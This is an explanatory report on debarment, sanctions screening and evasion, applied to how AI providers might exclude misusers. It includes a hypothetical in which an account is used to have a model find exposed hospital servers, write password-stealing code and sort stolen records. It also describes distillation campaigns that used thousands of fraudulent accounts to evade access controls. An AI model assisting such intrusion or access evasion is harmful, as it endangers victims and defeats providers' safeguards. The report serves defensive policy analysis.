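The EU protects its budget with the Early Detection and Exclusion System (EDES). The EU body that awards the money decides whether to exclude a firm. If there is no final judgment or administrative decision against the firm, that body first asks a central panel for a recommendation, which can rest on established facts. The grounds include fraud, corruption, grave professional misconduct and serious breaches of earlier contracts. Unless a judgment sets the period, exclusion can last up to five years for fraud or corruption and up to three for professional misconduct. A firm can avoid exclusion by showing that it has taken adequate corrective measures.

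The UK created a newer debarment list under the Procurement Act 2023. According to the UK government's *Debarment Review Service (DRS)*, the service investigates suppliers on a minister's behalf. Some grounds are mandatory, mostly convictions for serious offences, and others are discretionary, such as professional misconduct. The government's *Debarment List* states that public buyers must exclude a supplier listed on a mandatory ground and may exclude one listed on a discretionary ground. As with present responsibility in the United States, exclusion also requires that the circumstances be continuing or likely to occur again.

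The UK regime took effect on 24 February 2025. In August 2026, in reply to a freedom of information request, the Ministry of Defence (2026) confirmed that the debarment list was still empty, which shows how slowly a list can fill when each entry needs an investigation and a minister's decision. British suppliers may still have lost contracts over misconduct, because individual buyers can exclude a supplier from a particular tender without the list.

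### A hypothetical case: a staff account in an intrusion campaign

Suppose Larkfield, a software firm with sixty employees, builds case-management tools for a US federal agency and has a business account with a frontier model provider. Over nine days, someone using one employee's login asks the model to find exposed servers at thirty hospitals, write code that steals passwords, and sort through patient records taken from two of the hospitals. The provider closes the account. The federal agency hears of it and considers debarment.

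No court has convicted anyone, and breaking a model provider's terms is not a breach of a government contract. None of the specific causes for debarment that an agency can prove without a conviction clearly fits, so the agency would need the catch-all cause. Helping to break into hospitals is probably serious enough, if the agency can connect it to Larkfield's trustworthiness as a contractor. A later conviction for theft would give the agency a firmer cause, and an indictment for theft would be enough to suspend the firm in the meantime.

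The provider's best evidence is the prompts and the model's answers. The requests to find exposed servers might pass for a security test on their own, but sorting stolen patient records is very hard to explain innocently. Payment data ties the account to Larkfield's company card. Infrastructure traces, such as the internet addresses behind the logins and the server that received the stolen passwords, could match the hospitals' logs.

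Together these would probably satisfy the preponderance standard on what the account did, but they are much weaker evidence of who was using it. An intruder with a stolen password would leave the same prompts and card number, and might even work through the employee's laptop. To identify the person, the agency would need evidence from Larkfield, such as door records, chat messages or an interview with the employee.

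**Whose conduct counts.** The answer depends on which of several stories is true.

- Suppose that an outsider stole the login. No one at Larkfield did anything that the agency could impute to the firm, and at most the agency could complain about poor security.
- Suppose instead that the employee was extorting hospitals in his spare time. This was outside his duties, so the agency would have to show that Larkfield knew of it or acquiesced. Some providers warn business customers about repeated violations. If Larkfield's administrator received such a warning and ignored it, the agency has an argument for acquiescence. The agency could also try to debar the employee himself, but only if he does business with the government or might reasonably be expected to.
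- The worst version for Larkfield is that the employee was after a rival's bid, which he believed one of the hospitals held, and Larkfield then used it to win a contract. By accepting the benefit, the firm gave the agency evidence that it knew. Managers who had reason to know could face debarment too.

If the employee was acting in his spare time and an administrator missed the warning, Larkfield could mitigate by reporting the matter quickly, preserving and handing over its logs, and dismissing the employee. It should also give each member of staff a separate login and make someone responsible for reading the provider's warnings. An administrative agreement then seems the most likely outcome. If Larkfield deleted the logs, it could expect much less leniency.

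**Length.** If the agency debarred Larkfield, the exclusion would probably last no more than three years, and the official would consider any months the firm had already spent suspended. The other systems would treat the same facts differently.

| System | Likely ground | Length |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Catch-all cause, or theft after a conviction | Generally up to 3 years |
| World Bank | Fraud, but only if connected with a Bank-financed project | Baseline of at least 3 years, then until the firm meets the conditions |
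| European Union | Grave professional misconduct | Up to 3 years |
| United Kingdom | Professional misconduct (discretionary) | Until the ground lapses, normally within 5 years |

The World Bank would have no case over an ordinary hospital break-in, because its rules cover only its own projects. It could act if, for example, Larkfield had used phishing emails to cheat in a Bank-financed tender.

### Where the rules fit model misuse and where they strain

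A model provider deciding whether to let Larkfield back in could use much of this with few changes, since it also has to judge future conduct, in its case whether the firm is likely to misuse the model again. The imputation rules would help it decide whether to ban one employee or all sixty. Larkfield could learn from the seventeen factors what to do to regain access. The equivalent of an administrative agreement would be reinstatement on conditions, such as separate logins and a named person who answers the provider's warnings.

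The two standards of proof also suit how providers work. Misuse can do harm within hours, so a provider needs to be able to cut off access on adequate evidence and examine the case afterwards. Anthropic's Usage Policy lets it act on suspicion, which is reasonable for a temporary block. Under the debarment model, however, a suspension lapses unless someone then proves the case to a higher standard. A provider that adopted this rule would have to prove serious misuse within a set period or restore the account.

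Anonymous individuals are much harder to deal with, because they can open another account instead of answering the case. Anyone who did appeal would have to give up their anonymity to prove their present responsibility. That requirement may be fair for someone the provider caught stealing patient records, but it's harder to justify when a classifier has mistakenly flagged a journalist living under a repressive government.

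Dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful uses, pose a different problem for the rules. A debarment case normally concerns something that has already happened, such as a bribe or a false invoice, but a provider usually sees only a request and may never learn what the user did with the answer. If the activity on Larkfield's account had stopped after the search for exposed servers, the provider would have had an ambiguous request and no victim. In most of biology, no client's permission can settle whether such a request is legitimate, and the preponderance standard is little help because the same words are as likely to come from a student as from a poisoner.

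Debarment terms are also based on the assumption that a firm can reform. Three years gives a company time to replace its managers and build a compliance programme. A hacking group that works for a government does not intend to reform, so a provider that copied the three-year limit would have to readmit it on schedule or find new grounds to extend the ban. Conditional release avoids that problem because the group would have to show that it had changed before being readmitted. But the provider would then need staff to judge whether an applicant had changed. The World Bank does this by examining how a company's controls work, and an individual has no such controls.

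The last difficulty is the labour. An American official who debars a firm works from a written record, considers the firm's arguments and sends it a reasoned decision. To match this, Anthropic would have to do the same for about 63,000 accounts a day. A provider could realistically give that treatment only to a small share of its cases, such as those its investigators already take up by hand, and to business customers like Larkfield, where one ban cuts off many people who did nothing wrong.

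## Matching customers to listed names and owners

If an agency debarred Larkfield, other agencies could easily recognise the firm, because a company that wants public contracts has to bid under its real name. People on sanctions lists have no such reason to identify themselves, and many unlisted people share a name with someone listed. Banks deal with both problems by screening, and an AI provider using a list of names would have to do much the same.

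### The steps of screening

A firm first collects identifiers. For a person these are typically a name, date of birth, nationality and address. For a company they are its registered name, country and registration number. Entries on the SDN List often contain the same kinds of detail, along with passport numbers and aliases.

Software then normalises the names by removing differences that don't matter. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, converted company names and addresses to lower case, stripped punctuation and spelled out abbreviations, so that "Ltd" became "limited". They warn that such rules can introduce errors. "St." can mean street or saint, so a careless rule would turn St. Mary's Lane into Street Mary's Lane.

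Next, the software scores how closely each customer's name resembles the names on the list. Comparing a million customers with ten thousand names takes ten billion comparisons, so some systems first reduce the number of names to score. OpenSanctions, which combines many governments' sanctions lists into one database, uses a search index to find a broad set of candidates and scores only those, according to its *Tuning the matching algorithm*.

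The firm also has to choose a threshold, the similarity score at which it flags a customer. OpenSanctions uses 0.7 out of 1 by default and suggests 0.8 or 0.85 for firms that want fewer false positives. OFAC does not recommend a threshold for its own search tool and leaves the choice to each firm.

Any threshold trades false flags against missed matches. When Allen and Hatfield raised theirs from 80 to 95 out of 100, a larger share of the flags from conventional methods were correct, but those methods missed far more true matches. Legal risk pushes firms towards a low threshold. According to *OFAC Lists FAQ 892*, a commentary on OFAC's guidance, OFAC treated "weak algorithms" as an aggravating factor in its case against the payments company Payoneer. A false flag takes up some of the firm's staff time and delays the customer.

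Finally, a person reviews the flags, using a sequence of questions that OFAC gives firms. If the customer is a person and the list entry is a ship, there is no match. If only one of two or more names agrees, such as the surname, there is normally no match either. Otherwise the reviewer compares the whole entry with everything the firm knows about the customer, and seeks more information if a lot is missing. The reviewer then checks whether several details agree.

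### How the Treasury's search tool scores names

OFAC's free tool for searching its lists compares names using two algorithms, according to the agency's *Sanctions List Search Tool*. Jaro-Winkler measures how many letters two names share and in what order, and Soundex compares how the names sound.

The Jaro-Winkler measure comes from census work. Winkler, a statistician at the US Census Bureau, built on an earlier measure by Matthew Jaro. Clerks who match records from two surveys have to cope with typing errors. Porter and Winkler found in *Approximate String Comparison and its Effect on an Advanced Record Linkage System* that many lists contain errors in more than 20 percent of first names.

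For two names *a* and *b*, the Jaro similarity is:

J = ⅓ × ( m/|a| + m/|b| + (m − t)/m )

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the names and m is the number of matching letters. Two letters match if they are the same and their positions differ by at most half the length of the longer name, rounded down, minus one. The term t is half the number of matching letters that appear in a different order, so "Brian" and "Brain" have one transposition. If no letters match, J is zero.

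Winkler added a bonus for names that begin the same way:

W = J + l × p × (1 − J)

The term l is the number of matching letters at the start, up to four, and p is usually 0.1. According to MathWorld's *Jaro-Winkler Distance*, the bonus usually applies only if J is above 0.7.

"Mohammed" and "Muhammad" are two spellings of one name. Each has eight letters, so matching letters may be up to three places apart. M, H, A, M, M and D match, so m is 6, and they appear in the same order, so t is 0. J is therefore ⅓ × (6/8 + 6/8 + 6/6) = 0.833. The spellings share only their first letter before they differ, so l is 1 and W = 0.833 + 1 × 0.1 × 0.167 = 0.85, or 85 on a scale of 100.

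"Maria" and "Mario" score higher, although one is usually a woman's name and the other a man's. Four of their five letters match, so J is 0.867, and those four come at the start, which raises W to 0.92. A firm that used only Jaro-Winkler with a threshold of 0.90 would flag Maria when searching for Mario but miss Muhammad when searching for Mohammed.

Soundex would match Muhammad with Mohammed. It keeps a name's first letter, ignores the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar sounds sharing a digit, so both spellings become M530. But Maria and Mario also share a code, M600, so Soundex can't distinguish them.

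OFAC's Sanctions List Search tool scores names in two ways. It compares the whole name with each full name on the list using Jaro-Winkler, and it splits the name into parts and compares those using both Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, which matches names that sound alike. The user sees the higher of the two scores. OFAC added another algorithm in 2021 (*What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search*, 2021). Allen and Hatfield list edit distance among the tool's methods. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into another. Mohammed and Muhammad, two spellings of the same name, are two substitutions apart, while Maria and Mario, which are different names, are only one apart.

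Only the name affects the score. A 25-year-old customer with the same name as a listed 80-year-old man would score 100, and the reviewer would have to notice the difference in age.

### Why most flags are false

Very few customers are on any sanctions list, so even an accurate screen flags far more innocent people than listed ones. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical bank that has 1,000,000 customers, 100 of them listed, and software that detects 95 percent of the listed customers. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent customers the software flags.

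| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Listed customers flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Listed customers missed | 5 | 5 |
| Innocent customers flagged | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 8.7% |

If r is the share of customers who are listed, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f). In the illustration, r is 0.0001, so this share depends mostly on f. For at least half the flags to be correct, the software could flag no more than about one in 10,500 unlisted customers.

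Banks seldom publish their own figures, but EU lawmakers also found that most flagged transactions turn out, after checking, to involve no listed party. JD Supra's *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening* quotes this finding. Instant transfers leave no time for a person to review a flag, so the Instant Payment Regulation requires payment firms to check their own customers at least daily instead of screening the parties to each instant transfer. An AI provider would have a similar reason to screen accounts instead of individual requests, since chatbot users also expect an answer within seconds.

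Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, invented 12,200 customers of a Turkish bank and screened them against the UK and EU sanctions lists. Of these, 1,200 represented people on the lists. Software that compared only names wrongly flagged 135.5 customers for every 1,000 screened. A simple rule that cleared anyone whose date of birth clearly conflicted with the list reduced this to 24.4.

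A real bank would see lower rates, because Huyut deliberately included many namesakes and people with similar surnames, but the size of the reduction shows how much one extra identifier helps. The rule also has to tolerate clerical errors. Half of the test's listed people had dates with small errors, such as a swapped day and month, and a stricter rule requiring an exact match missed about half of the listed people whom the software had flagged.

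The software found every listed person whose name was spelled exactly as on the list, but only 69 percent of those whose Arabic names appeared in Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding a method that compares names using a language model's numerical representations raised this to 74 percent. Reviewers could not catch the remaining 26 percent because the software never flagged them.

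Language models can also take over part of the review. In Huyut's test, three open-weight models applied a written bank policy to the flags and passed on between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000, fewer than the date rule did. They also wrongly cleared between 1.5 and 2.2 percent of the listed people. Huyut first found that the models were about as safe as the date rule, but then discovered that he had built the dates of 21 test customers incorrectly. When those customers were excluded, the rule missed nobody and the models no longer met his safety standard. He concluded that a bank should use such models only behind a fixed date check and send every doubt about a name to a person.

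Allen and Hatfield tested language models on pairs of company names and addresses. The models had to accept "Havin Bank Ltd" as "Havin Bank Limited" and reject "Haven Banking Co." Compared with the best conventional method, the larger models cut false positives by 92 percent and found 11 percent more true matches. They took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons, which conventional software finished in seven milliseconds, so Allen and Hatfield propose using them only for uncertain cases.

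If the 92 percent reduction held for the bank in the table, its 10,000 false flags would fall to 800, still more than eight for every correct one. It may not hold, because half of the pairs in the test were true matches, a much larger share than among the bank's flags. Allen and Hatfield also left out personal names and tested companies from ten mostly Western countries, while the most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi.

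### TransUnion v. Ramirez

The US Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) involved a firm that relied on names alone. TransUnion, one of the three large American credit bureaus, sells reports on people's finances to lenders and shops. Soon after the 11 September 2001 attacks, it began offering an extra service that warned buyers of a report if the consumer's name might match one on OFAC's list. According to Nixon Peabody's *Son of Spokeo Article III standing in class actions* (2021), the software for some time compared only first and last names, ignoring dates of birth, social security numbers and middle initials.

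In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealership ran a credit check, and a salesperson told him it would not sell to him because his name was on a terrorist list. The next day Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file. The company sent him a copy without the warning, along with the legally required summary of his rights. A day later it sent a second letter that mentioned the possible match but did not include the summary.

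Ramirez sued in 2012 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". He also claimed that TransUnion had broken its duties to send consumers their complete files and to include a summary of their rights each time.

The case became a class action for 8,185 people who had received similar letters from TransUnion during a set period. The number of people with a false warning was presumably larger, since most consumers never ask for their file. The two sides agreed that TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 class members to outside businesses during that period. It had kept the warnings about the other 6,332 in its own files.

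The jury awarded $7,337.30 to each class member, of which $6,353.08 was meant to punish TransUnion and the rest was statutory damages. The whole award came to more than $60 million. An appeals court reduced the punitive damages, bringing the total to about $40 million.

On 25 June 2021 the Supreme Court overturned that award by five votes to four. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion summed up its rule as "No concrete harm, no standing", where standing means the right to bring a case in federal court. Besides a breach of a statute, the plaintiff needed an injury like those that courts have traditionally recognised.

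The 1,853 people whose warnings had reached businesses had a concrete injury, because telling a business that a customer may be a terrorist resembles defamation. TransUnion argued that it had called them only "potential" matches, which was technically true. Larkin reports in *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action* that the Court rejected this argument. The other 6,332 could not claim damages in federal court, because nobody outside TransUnion had seen the false warnings about them. The Court found that only Ramirez had standing for the claims about the letters.

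Justice Thomas and three colleagues dissented. Thomas argued that Congress had given each consumer a personal right to an accurate file, and that violating that right was enough for a lawsuit. He also pointed out that the ruling might not help companies much, since consumers could bring the same claims in state courts, where the federal limits on standing do not automatically apply. Justice Kagan doubted that the risk to the 6,332 was speculative, given that TransUnion's business was selling such reports.

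The majority assumed that TransUnion had broken the law for the whole class and disagreed with the dissenters about who could sue, so the ruling did not approve matching on names alone. The Act covers credit reporting, so an AI provider that turned someone away over a shared name would not necessarily face the same claim. But the ruling is relevant to any exclusion list that providers share, because a false match sent to other providers resembles the case of the 1,853 people whose reports were sent out, while one that stays in a single provider's files resembles that of the other 6,332.

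### The 50 percent rule

Even accurate name matching misses unlisted companies that listed parties own. OFAC's 50 percent rule blocks these companies if listed parties own at least half, counting both direct and indirect stakes. In August 2014, OFAC reversed its earlier guidance and began adding together the stakes of separate listed owners, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership*.

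Suppose X and Y are on the SDN List and have an interest in Larkfield, either directly or through two holding companies, A and B, which are not on the list. The table applies the rule to five arrangements.

| Who owns what | Is Larkfield blocked? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| X owns 25% of Larkfield and Y owns another 25% | Yes | The two stakes add up to 50% |
| X owns 60% of A, and A owns 50% of Larkfield | Yes | A is blocked, so its whole 50% stake counts |
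| X owns 49% of A, and A owns 100% of Larkfield | No | A is not blocked, so none of its stake counts |
| X owns 50% of A and 10% of Larkfield, and A owns 40% of Larkfield | Yes | X's 10% and A's 40% add up to 50% |
| X owns 25% of A and 25% of B, and each of them owns 50% of Larkfield | No | Neither A nor B is blocked |

OFAC checks at each link in the ownership chain whether blocked parties own at least half of the company. If they do, OFAC treats the company as blocked and counts its full stake in the next company, rather than multiplying the percentages along the chain. If a blocked person owns 60 percent of a company that owns half of Larkfield, Larkfield is blocked, even though the person's economic interest in it is only 30 percent. If the person instead owns 49 percent of a company that owns all of Larkfield, their economic interest is 49 percent, but that stake does not block Larkfield.

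The rule concerns ownership, not control. If X owned 49 percent of Larkfield but appointed its whole board, the rule would not block the company. OFAC still advises caution with companies that listed people control, because it may list those companies later. UK sanctions also cover companies that a listed person controls, and Anthropic's regional restrictions take control into account too.

A screener can add up shareholdings, but owners can rearrange them so that the total falls below half. Control is closer to what the authorities care about, but a screener may have to judge it from board appointments, loans or family ties, and two firms could reach different answers from the same facts.

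Even the simpler test requires information that no sanctions list contains. To clear Larkfield, a bank would need to know the shareholders of Larkfield, A and any company above A. OFAC urges firms to make appropriate checks for relevant stakes, but it does not publish a list of every company the rule blocks.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department tried to bring a similar test to the Entity List. Until September 2025, the list's licence requirements did not automatically extend to a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiaries, so a supplier that needed a licence to ship to the parent might lawfully ship to a subsidiary without one.

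On 29 September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any entity at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties, alone or together. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues at Skadden) explains that the rule also covered foreign companies owned by parties on the Military End User List or under certain Treasury sanctions. A temporary licence exempted some dealings, mainly with companies in allied countries.

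The rule lasted six weeks. On 30 October the United States announced that it would suspend the rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China, which agreed to pause its own new restrictions on rare-earth exports for that year. The suspension covered affiliates of listed companies everywhere, not only Chinese ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's formal notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), took effect on 10 November 2025 and provided for the rule to return automatically a year later.

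The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule on hold until 10 January 2027. The Bureau gave no reason for choosing a two-month extension. The rule will then come back into force unless the Bureau acts again.

BIS estimated that the first year's suspension would spare companies 245 licence applications. That estimate leaves out most of the work, because an exporter has to check the owners of many customers to find the few that need a licence. An AI provider that had tied its own refusals to the Entity List would have had to build such checks in October 2025, could have dropped them in November, and might need them again in January 2027, though nothing about the subsidiaries would have changed.

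### What AI providers know about their customers

OpenSanctions advises reducing false positives by supplying a person's birth date and nationality, or a company's registration or tax number, along with the name. Banks collect such details when they open an account. AI providers usually hold much less, and what they hold depends on how the customer reaches the model.

| Customer | What the provider usually holds | What that allows |
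|---|---|---|
| Consumer on a free plan | Email address, internet addresses, perhaps a phone number and a name the user typed | Almost no reliable matching to a sanctions list |
| Consumer who pays | The same, plus payment details | Name matching with many false positives |
| Consumer who has passed an identity check | Verified name, date of birth and document number | Matching about as good as a bank's |
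| Business with an API account | Company name, billing address, an administrator's email address, sometimes a tax number | Good matching of the company, but not of its owners or staff |
| Customer of a cloud platform | Often little, since the platform holds the contract and billing records | Matching by the platform |
| User of another company's app, or of a reseller | Usually nothing that identifies the person | No matching, unless the intermediary does it |

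Names that users type in themselves are nearly useless for finding listed people. Someone who knows he is on the SDN List can type any name, while an honest user with the same name will probably enter it. If only 10 of the 100 listed customers in the earlier illustration gave their real names, the software would flag nine or ten of them along with the same 10,000 innocent customers, and about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

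Scale makes this worse, but the main obstacle is missing customer information, not labour. A provider with 100 million users and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would flag 100,000 innocent people. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for four or five people, which a large provider could afford. But OFAC's procedure has reviewers compare dates of birth, addresses and passport numbers, and an account with only an email address contains none of these.

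The provider could ask flagged users for identity documents. A passport is good evidence of whether someone is the person on a list, though it is poor evidence of where they live, which was the difficulty with Anthropic's regional rule. The burden would be uneven, because OFAC's lists contain many Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi names, and innocent people with similar names would be asked to send their passports to a chatbot company. Some would refuse, and the provider would then have to decide whether to ban them based only on a name.

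For business accounts, a tax or registration number identifies the company, so false positives should be rare. Ownership is harder to check because a company can open an API account with a credit card without telling the provider who its shareholders are. The provider could buy ownership data or require customers to declare their owners. Either would be reasonable for a company spending millions of dollars a year, but hard to justify for a two-person firm spending $40 a month.

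Cloud platforms are better placed than model developers to match customers to listed names and owners, because they already have contracts with their corporate customers and screen them under the same US sanctions. A developer that sells through a platform can rely on those checks, but the platform will not know whom the developer has banned unless the developer tells it.

A provider may not know the names of people it has banned itself, so it has to match on email addresses, payment cards, devices and internet addresses. These also need some normalising. Gmail, for instance, delivers mail for j.smith+work and jsmith to the same mailbox, so comparing the raw text would treat one person as two. Normalised email addresses can be compared exactly, which makes false positives rare, but a banned person can avoid a match by opening a new mailbox.

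Matching customers by internet address can flag too many people. A whole university or mobile network may share a few addresses, so a ban based on one abuser's address could block thousands of students. Company payment cards cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. If a firm pays for sixty separate accounts with one card, a match on that card flags all sixty.

OFAC developed a method for handling clues of this kind for what it calls weak aliases, such as "Hassan the Old" in one SDN List entry. It looked for aliases that were short, contained digits, consisted of nicknames or referred to places, and its staff then decided which ones to mark as weak. OFAC does not expect firms to search for weak aliases, but it expects that they may help a firm check a match found through other information.

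By those criteria most online handles would count as weak. A provider could treat internet addresses the same way. Sharing a university network with a banned account should not by itself get a new account banned. If the new account also uses the banned user's payment card, the shared network makes it more likely that the same person is behind both.

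## Evasion through shell companies, new identities and resold accounts

People who know how screening works can evade it by changing the details it checks. A banned user can open a new email account, and a company on a sanctions or debarment list can move its business to a firm that is not on one. Investigators have tracked companies doing this for years, and in 2026 Anthropic and several outside researchers published comparable evidence about access to frontier models.

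### Successor firms

A blacklisted company can close and reopen under another name with the same staff, customers and equipment. Subpart 9.4 of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation addresses this by treating a firm founded after a debarment as a possible affiliate of the debarred one if it has the same or similar managers, owners or main employees. An agency can then extend the debarment to the new firm, but only if someone notices the resemblance.

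The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated payments to excluded contractors in *Excluded Parties List System* (2009), named after the database that preceded SAM.gov. It found that some had evaded exclusion by operating under different identities, while others received new contracts without doing so. The Navy, for example, suspended one company after an employee sabotaged repairs on an aircraft carrier, then gave it three new contracts less than a month later because the contracting officer had not checked the database.

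Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, also kept trading under its own name for almost three years after OFAC sanctioned it in April 2022. OFAC sanctioned Hydra, an online drug market, in the same action, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia-Based Hydra, World's Largest Darknet Market*. Garantex handled at least $96 billion in transactions between April 2019 and March 2025, according to a US official's figure quoted by the news site CyberScoop, though part of that came before the listing.

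Garantex, a sanctioned Russian cryptocurrency exchange, changed its name only after police seized its website. On 6 March 2025 the United States, Germany and Finland took its web domain and froze more than $26 million in cryptocurrency, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). About a week later a new exchange called Grinex appeared, and Garantex moved its customers and funds there. Yellow's *Sanctioned Russian Exchange Resurfaces as Grinex, Processes $36M in Transactions* reports that the analysis firm Global Ledger found direct connections between the two. OFAC listed Grinex on 14 August 2025, five months after it opened, and by then it had handled billions of dollars, according to the Treasury.

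Grinex kept operating even after that. It suspended operations on 16 April 2026, after thieves took about $13.7 million from it, according to ThaiCERT's *Crypto Platform Grinex Shuts Down After $13.7 Million Breach* (2026). Garantex itself had also kept some business going through services on the messaging app Telegram, according to research by Transparency International's Russian branch described in ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions* (2025).

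Stark Industries Solutions, a British-registered "bulletproof" host, began moving its network to other companies before it was sanctioned. Bulletproof hosts rent out servers and ignore complaints about what customers do with them, and hackers working for Russia, Iran, North Korea and China had used Stark's. *One Step Ahead*, a report by the security company Recorded Future, reconstructs the move from public internet registries. In April 2025, Stark transferred blocks of its internet addresses to a two-month-old Russian company. On 8 May, Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reported from a leaked document that the EU was about to sanction Stark's two founders. Five days later, a new Moldovan company appeared in the registry and took over Stark's main network.

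The EU sanctioned Stark, its owner and its chief executive on 20 May. On 29 May Stark's parent company, PQ.Hosting, announced that it had ceased to exist and that THE.Hosting had taken over everything under new owners. The legal entity behind the new brand was WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment agency. The EU had mentioned PQ.Hosting in its reasons for the sanctions but had not sanctioned it, and Recorded Future thought this omission may have been critical.

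The new companies were easy to connect through their contact details, though name screening would have missed the links. One person's email address appeared in the registry records of the Moldovan company, the Russian one and THE.Hosting. The Krebs on Security article *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) adds that the Moldovan successor had reused a phone number from PQ.Hosting.

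Recorded Future's conclusion that the sanctions had been "largely ineffective" was fair in the summer of 2025. But in May 2026, Dutch investigators seized 800 servers and arrested two men connected with the successor companies, Krebs on Security reported. The men were suspected of breaking the EU sanctions, according to Daily Security Review's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Stark Industries Servers, Arrests Two*. The listing gave the Dutch grounds to act against the people who took over the business, though it did not stop the business from moving.

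Cryptomus, a payment platform popular with cybercrime services, has changed its name several times since 2022. It became Heleket after Canada fined it C$176 million in 2025, though Heleket's support agent denies any connection, according to Krebs on Security's *U.K. Sanctions Cryptomus for RU Money Laundering* (2026).

| Business | Official action | New name and when it appeared | Action against the successor |
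|---|---|---|---|
| Garantex | US sanctions, April 2022; website seized 6 March 2025 | Grinex, about a week after the seizure | US sanctions, 14 August 2025 |
| Stark Industries | EU sanctions, 20 May 2025 | THE.Hosting, 9 days after the listing | Dutch arrests, May 2026 |
| Cryptomus | Canadian fine, October 2025 | Heleket, later in 2025 | UK sanctions, 8 October 2026 |

The companies reappeared under new names within days or weeks, and the authorities took between five months and a year to act against them. These are only the cases that investigators solved, so the usual delay may be longer. Some listed companies presumably also tried to reopen and failed, but such attempts are rarely reported.

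### Relatives, nominees and stakes just under half

An owner can keep control of a company while transferring it to someone else on paper. In March 2022, the day before the EU sanctioned him, the Russian billionaire Andrey Melnichenko gave up his interest in the trust that held his fertiliser and coal companies, and his wife became the beneficiary. The EU sanctioned her that June. A bank that checked only the new owner's name would have cleared her for those three months, even though the timing of the transfer and the family tie were obvious warning signs.

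A nominee, someone who holds an asset on another person's behalf, is harder to spot than a spouse. The Dutch company register listed another Dutch company as WorkTitans' sole shareholder. Krebs found the person behind that company by matching its phone number to a social media profile, then connected him to a hosting firm that had long supplied Stark.

The 50 percent rule gives owners a figure to stay below, and OFAC has used that figure in a settlement. In January 2019 it removed the energy and aluminium group En+ from the SDN List after the company's listed owner, Oleg Deripaska, agreed to cut his stake from about 70 percent to about 45 percent. OFAC also limited his voting rights and required a board with a majority of independent directors. An owner who sells down to 45 percent on his own initiative gets the same result under the ownership test without those conditions. A screener would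 have to check what else changed. If the buyer is a former employee, or the same people still run the company, the owner has probably given up little control.

### Intermediaries abroad

Goods and services can also reach an excluded party through an unlisted company in a third country. In 2024 US investigators began looking into whether Megaspeed International, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, was routing restricted Nvidia AI chips to buyers in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not sell to.

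The Commerce Department added six Megaspeed companies to the Entity List on 24 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. It also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Three of the Megaspeed companies, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, don't have "Megaspeed" in their names. With the Affiliates Rule on hold, the department had to find and name each company, and any sister company it missed remains off the list.

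US officials describe a significant risk that the companies would divert chips, which does not establish that all of them did. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex an error and denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. Singapore's prime minister said local authorities had investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive and found no basis for further prosecution, because the chips had only passed through the country. Singapore is still examining whether Megaspeed broke local law.

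Nvidia could act so much sooner because a seller can refuse a buyer on suspicion alone. An AI provider can do the same, but only if it can identify the buyer.

### The distillation campaigns of February 2026

The most detailed evidence about evasion of AI access rules comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and training their own models on the answers.

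| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the requests sought | What tied the accounts to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe versions of sensitive answers | Request metadata, which led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, image understanding | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
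| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic used request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request apart from its text, and also compared internet addresses. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent their traffic in sync.

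Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. An ordinary business that depends on a model in its product would probably test the new version before switching, so a sudden switch across many accounts is a sign of coordination.

The total works out to roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a limit on use per account would have caught little. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts and averaged more than 3,400 exchanges on each. Anthropic says Moonshot's accounts came through several routes, which made them harder to recognize as one operation.

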